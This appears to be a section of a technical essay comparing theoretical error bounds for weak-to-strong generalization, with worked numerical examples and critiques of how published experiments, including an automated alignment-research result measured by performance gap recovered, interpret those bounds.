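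| Wei and colleagues, pseudolabels | 2α/(c_W − 1) | 2c_Wμ/(c_W − 1) | α < 1/3 in every class; c_W > 3 for small sets | c_W | μ ≥ α(c_W − 3)/(2c_W) |
| Variant by Lang and colleagues | d − α + 2qα | 2ρ | bad-to-good constant above α/(1 − α); low d and ρ | nothing | d + 2ρ ≥ 2α(1 − q) |
| Cai and colleagues | none | max{(c_W + 1)/(c_W − 1), 3} × 4μ/γ | supervisor leads by γ > 0 in every group; c_W > 1 within groups | roughly μ | slack ≥ α |
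| Lang and colleagues, full | [d − α(2c′ − 1)]/(1 − 2c′α) | 2c′αρ/(1 − 2c′α) | good-to-bad c_L > 0; d and ρ not extreme | nothing | d ≥ 2c′α(1 − α − ρ) |
| Lang and colleagues, simplified | d + α(1 − 3c_L/2) | 2αρ/(1 − 2α) | as above, with a stricter limit on d and ρ | nothing | d + slack ≥ 3c_Lα/2 |

In the last column, "vacuous" has the second sense, meaning that the bound is no lower than the supervisor's error rate. If a precondition fails, the bound guarantees nothing, whatever number the formula gives.

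For a consistent student, every bound in the table that contains d has the form d + α − 2k, where k is the corrected mass the theorem guarantees. With independent views, k is α times the student's accuracy, and in the full theorem of Lang and colleagues it is c′ times that. In the simplified theorem k = 3c_Lα/4, and in the variant k = (1 − q)α. The pseudolabel theorem also fits this form, and at d = α its k is α(c_W − 2)/(c_W − 1), which is half the supervisor's mistakes at c_W = 3 and three quarters of them at c_W = 5.

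The slack terms differ more than the main terms. At α = 0.2, each percentage point of inconsistency adds 2 points to the bound in the variant, but only 0.67 in the simplified theorem and 0.29 in the full theorem if c_L is 0.5. Lang and colleagues note that their coefficient is smaller when α is below a third. In the pseudolabel theorem, each point of separation error adds between 2 and 3 points to the bound. Even with c_W at its cap, a separation error of 0.04 is enough to remove the whole guarantee at α = 0.2, and 0.015 is enough at α = 0.3.

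Lang and colleagues also object that the pseudolabel theorem requires knowing c_W before training, because c_W sets the weights in the objective. This is true, but c_W affects the choice of student only through the weight on inconsistency relative to disagreement. That ratio is 2c_W/(c_W + 1), which rises from 1.5 at c_W = 3 towards 2 as c_W grows. An underestimate of c_W also still gives a valid, though weaker, guarantee as long as it stays above 3, because data that expand by a factor of 6 also expand by a factor of 4.

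### Why a c of 3 is not six times a c of 0.5

c_W and c_L are on different scales, so requiring a c_W above 3 is not necessarily stricter than requiring a c_L of 0.5. We can only partly convert one constant into the other.

If the supervisor's mistakes, taken together, expand by a factor of c_W, they reach correctly labelled examples that make up at least (c_W − 1)α of the class, or (c_W − 1)α/(1 − α) of all correctly labelled examples. A c_W of 3 therefore corresponds to a between-set constant of 0.22 at α = 0.1, 0.5 at α = 0.2, and 1 at the cap.

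This gives the bad-to-good constant for only one set, the set of all mistakes. The full theorem of Lang and colleagues also needs the good-to-bad constant, which can be very different, as it was on the negative IMDb reviews. Wei and colleagues require every small set in the class to expand, while Lang and colleagues require this only of sets that some possible student produces, and neither constant determines the other.

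### One class of 100 examples

Several of the bounds can be computed for the same small class of 100 examples. The supervisor labels 80 of them correctly and 20 wrongly. The 80 correctly labelled examples and ten of the wrongly labelled ones are all neighbours of each other. The other ten are neighbours only of each other.

A fully consistent student must give each of these two groups a single label. Its disagreement with the supervisor is lowest if it labels the large group correctly and copies the supervisor on the ten isolated examples. It then corrects ten mistakes and keeps ten, so both d and its true error are 0.10. The table compares this student with a perfect one.

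| | Trained student | Perfect student |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement d | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| True error | 0.10 | 0 |
| Triangle inequality | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Simplified theorem of Lang and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Full theorem of Lang and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Variant with q = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Pseudolabel theorem of Wei and colleagues | does not apply | does not apply |

The 80 correctly labelled examples reach half the mistakes, so c_L is 0.5. For the trained student, the simplified theorem gives a bound of 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. This bound is too high because the student gets all 80 right, not just three quarters of them. In the full theorem, c′ is about 0.56, as in the horror example, and the bound is (0.10 − 0.022)/0.778 = 0.10.

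In the variant, the ten isolated examples are half of the mistakes and reach no correct labels, so the minimum set size q must be at least 0.5 to exempt them from expansion. Any larger set of mistakes includes an example from the large group and reaches all 80 correct labels, so the bad-to-good constant is 1. The bound is 0.10 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.10, which equals the student's error. But q = 0.5 is also the share of mistakes that the student keeps, so choosing it already required knowing which mistakes the student could not correct.

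The pseudolabel theorem fails on the isolated ten because it requires an expansion factor above 3. The ten have no neighbours outside their own group, so their factor is 1, and it would be only 2 even if they were neighbours of the other ten mistakes. The sorting theorem fails for the same reason. The bound of Cai and colleagues also fails, because the supervisor gets every example in the isolated group wrong.

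The trained student's error is also at least α − d, or 0.10. The full theorem gives the same number as an upper limit, so the error must be exactly 0.10. For the perfect student, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.23, a range too wide to be of much use.

Even if ten mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours, the student's error can still be as high as the triangle inequality allows. Suppose instead that each of these ten mistakes has one correctly labelled neighbour, not shared with any other mistake, and that the other 70 correctly labelled examples have no neighbours. A consistent student can either correct the ten mistakes or get their ten neighbours wrong. In both cases d = 0.10, but the true error is 0.10 in the first and 0.30 in the second, which is the value from the triangle inequality. If training could produce the second student, c_L is 0, because the 70 correctly labelled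 examples that student gets right have no mislabelled neighbours.

### A different supervisor has a different c

If c stays fixed, halving α halves the main term of the pseudolabel theorem, which is two thirds of α at c_W = 4. It also halves α(1 − c_L), the lowest bound that the full theorem of Lang and colleagues can give. But c depends on the supervisor as well as the data, because the supervisor's labels determine which sets have to expand, so c may change when α does.

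In the class of 100 with its two groups, suppose a better supervisor makes only ten mistakes, so α falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the mistakes are on the ten isolated examples, none has a correctly labelled neighbour, so c_L falls to 0. The best-fitting consistent student copies all ten, and its error is 0.10, the same as under the worse supervisor. If the ten mistakes are in the large group instead, c_L rises to 1 and the student makes no mistakes. (A c_L of 1 requires a q of 1/9, so that the isolated examples, now correctly labelled, need not expand.) If we had kept c_L at 0.5, the formula α(1 − c_L) would have given 0.05 in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

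*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) cites the simplified theorem to support an approach that lowers α while keeping the distribution of examples similar. Lower α should help if c_L and the student's disagreement stay about the same, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

In the pseudolabel theorem, lowering the supervisor's worst error rate never weakens the guarantee. The theorem requires growth only from sets up to the size of that rate, so a lower rate means fewer sets have to grow and raises the cap on c_W. At the cap, the main term is 2α²/(1 − α), which falls roughly with the square of α.

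### Converting the bounds to the share of the gap closed

If a theorem limits the student's error to B, the student closes at least 1 − B/α of the gap between its supervisor and perfect labels. For the pseudolabel theorem with c_W at its cap, equal error rates in all classes and μ = 0, this is

share closed ≥ (1 − 3α)/(1 − α)

For the full theorem of Lang and colleagues with d = α and ρ = 0, it is

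share closed ≥ 1 − 2(1 − α)(1 − c_L)/(1 − α − c_Lα)

The table uses c_L = 0.8 for both theorems of Lang and colleagues.

| α | Pseudolabel theorem at the cap, μ = 0 | The same, μ = 0.01 | Full theorem, d = α | Full theorem, lowest possible d | Simplified theorem, d = α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% | 56% | 56% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 38% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 14% | 5% | 39% | 80% | 20% |

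The theorems assume different things about the data, so these columns are not a fair way to rank them. A bound reaches the cap only if every set as large as the supervisor's set of mistakes has the whole class as its neighbourhood. Idealised data can nearly meet this condition. In the Gaussian example of Wei and colleagues, when neighbourhoods are three times as wide as those that give a c_W of 1.5, every set of up to 16% of a class grows sixfold or until it fills the class. The guarantee for a supervisor with α = 0.16 is then 60%, against 62% at the cap. But wider neighbourhoods also cross class boundaries more easily, and the second column shows how much even a small separation error lowers the guarantee.

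All of these percentages are minimums, because the bounds only limit how large the student's error can be. A student guaranteed to close 50% of the gap may close all of it, and a negative figure does not mean the student will do worse than its weak labels. In the class of 100, the full theorem guarantees −14% for the perfect student, which closes 100% of the gap.

Expansion-based bounds guarantee a minimum share of the gap that the student closes, but a maximum requires a lower bound on the student's error. Such bounds have been proven for some random-feature models. For classification, if the student's measured disagreement with the weak labels, d, is below the weak labels' error rate, α, then the student's error is at least α − d, so it can close at most d/α of the gap. At α = 0.2, c_L = 0.8 and d = 0.16, this maximum is 80%, the same as the guaranteed minimum. At d = 0.20, the minimum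 drops to 50% and the maximum rises to 100%.

### Performance gap recovered

Experiments on language models usually report the performance gap recovered, or PGR, instead. If e* is the error of a strong model trained on true labels, then

PGR = (α − err(student))/(α − e*)

The share of the gap closed has the same numerator as PGR but divides it by α, so it equals PGR multiplied by 1 − e*/α. The two are equal if training on true labels would produce a perfect model. Otherwise, PGR is higher for any student that beats its supervisor, so a positive lower bound on the share closed is also a lower bound on PGR.

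The choice of ceiling can change how good a result looks. Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the student's is 0.11, so the student closes 45% of the gap to zero error. The same student has a PGR of 0.9 if a model trained on true labels has an error of 0.10, but a PGR of 0.5 if that model has an error of 0.02.

Burns and colleagues introduced PGR in 2023. Their results are now mostly of historical interest as a measure of what such training can achieve, because the models and methods have changed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, from 2026, shows how much the method matters. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising published methods, with Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen 3-4B-Base as the student, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Instances of the language model Claude then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 cumulative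 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97 on a chat dataset.

According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then vanished in production. So even a PGR close to 1 may not carry over from the setting in which it was optimised.

The supervisor and student models were the same throughout, so the jump from 0.23 to 0.97 is hard to explain by the supervisor's accuracy alone. Under the expansion bounds, a new training method might also make the student more consistent, or change which students training can produce and therefore which sets have to expand. PGR doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

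For the same reason, a PGR result alone can neither confirm nor refute the bounds. Students may do better than a bound guarantees, so a high PGR is compatible with any of the bounds, including a vacuous one. A low PGR would conflict with a bound only if the student's error exceeded the bound's value, and we need c, d and ρ as well as α to compute that value.

### A case with all the quantities measured

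Published experiments rarely report all of these quantities, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) does. It trains a model to outline cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. The supervisor is SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, with rules that remove some of its obvious errors. To apply a theorem about classification, the paper treats each image patch around a nucleus as an example that a model gets either right or wrong. For a non-overlapping nucleus, the model is right if its predicted outline overlaps the true one closely enough.

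| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Supervisor error rate α | 0.19 |
| Disagreement d | 0.17 |
| Inconsistent share ρ | 0.15 |
| Expansion c_L | 0.43 |
| Published bound (simplified theorem) | 0.32 |
| Student's true error | 0.16 |

The paper calls the bound "reasonably close" to the student's error, which its text gives as 0.17, and concludes that theory and experiment agree well. This is too generous, because the bound is twice the student's error and well above the supervisor's 0.19. It would also have held for a student much worse than its supervisor. The student closed about 16% of the gap, while the bound guaranteed −68%.

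It is also unclear whether the simplified theorem applies. With these values, it requires the student to disagree with the supervisor or be inconsistent on at most 26% of the patches. Based on the reported figures, this share is between 17% and 32%, depending on how much the disagreements and inconsistencies overlap.

The full theorem has a looser precondition, and the same measurements give a bound of 0.25, or −32% of the gap, which is better but still no evidence of improvement. To guarantee any improvement at this level of disagreement and inconsistency, c_L would have to be about 0.63. Even a fully consistent student would need a c_L of 0.50, above the measured 0.43. The result is therefore compatible with the theorem but is only a weak test of it.

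The negative IMDb reviews are a more favourable case. With α = 0.11, d = 0.12 and c_L = 0.85, the full theorem limits a fully consistent student's error to about 0.05, which guarantees closing about 55% of the gap. The student actually closed 64%. But if it was inconsistent on more than about a quarter of these reviews, the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement.

The estimates of c_L can also be too high or too low. If the search over retrained students misses the set that expands least, the estimate is too high and the computed bound too low. Lang and colleagues also count a neighbour only if their paraphrasing procedure finds it, which makes the estimate too low and the bound too high. A student whose error slightly exceeded a computed bound would therefore not refute the theorem, since the estimate of c_L could be too high.
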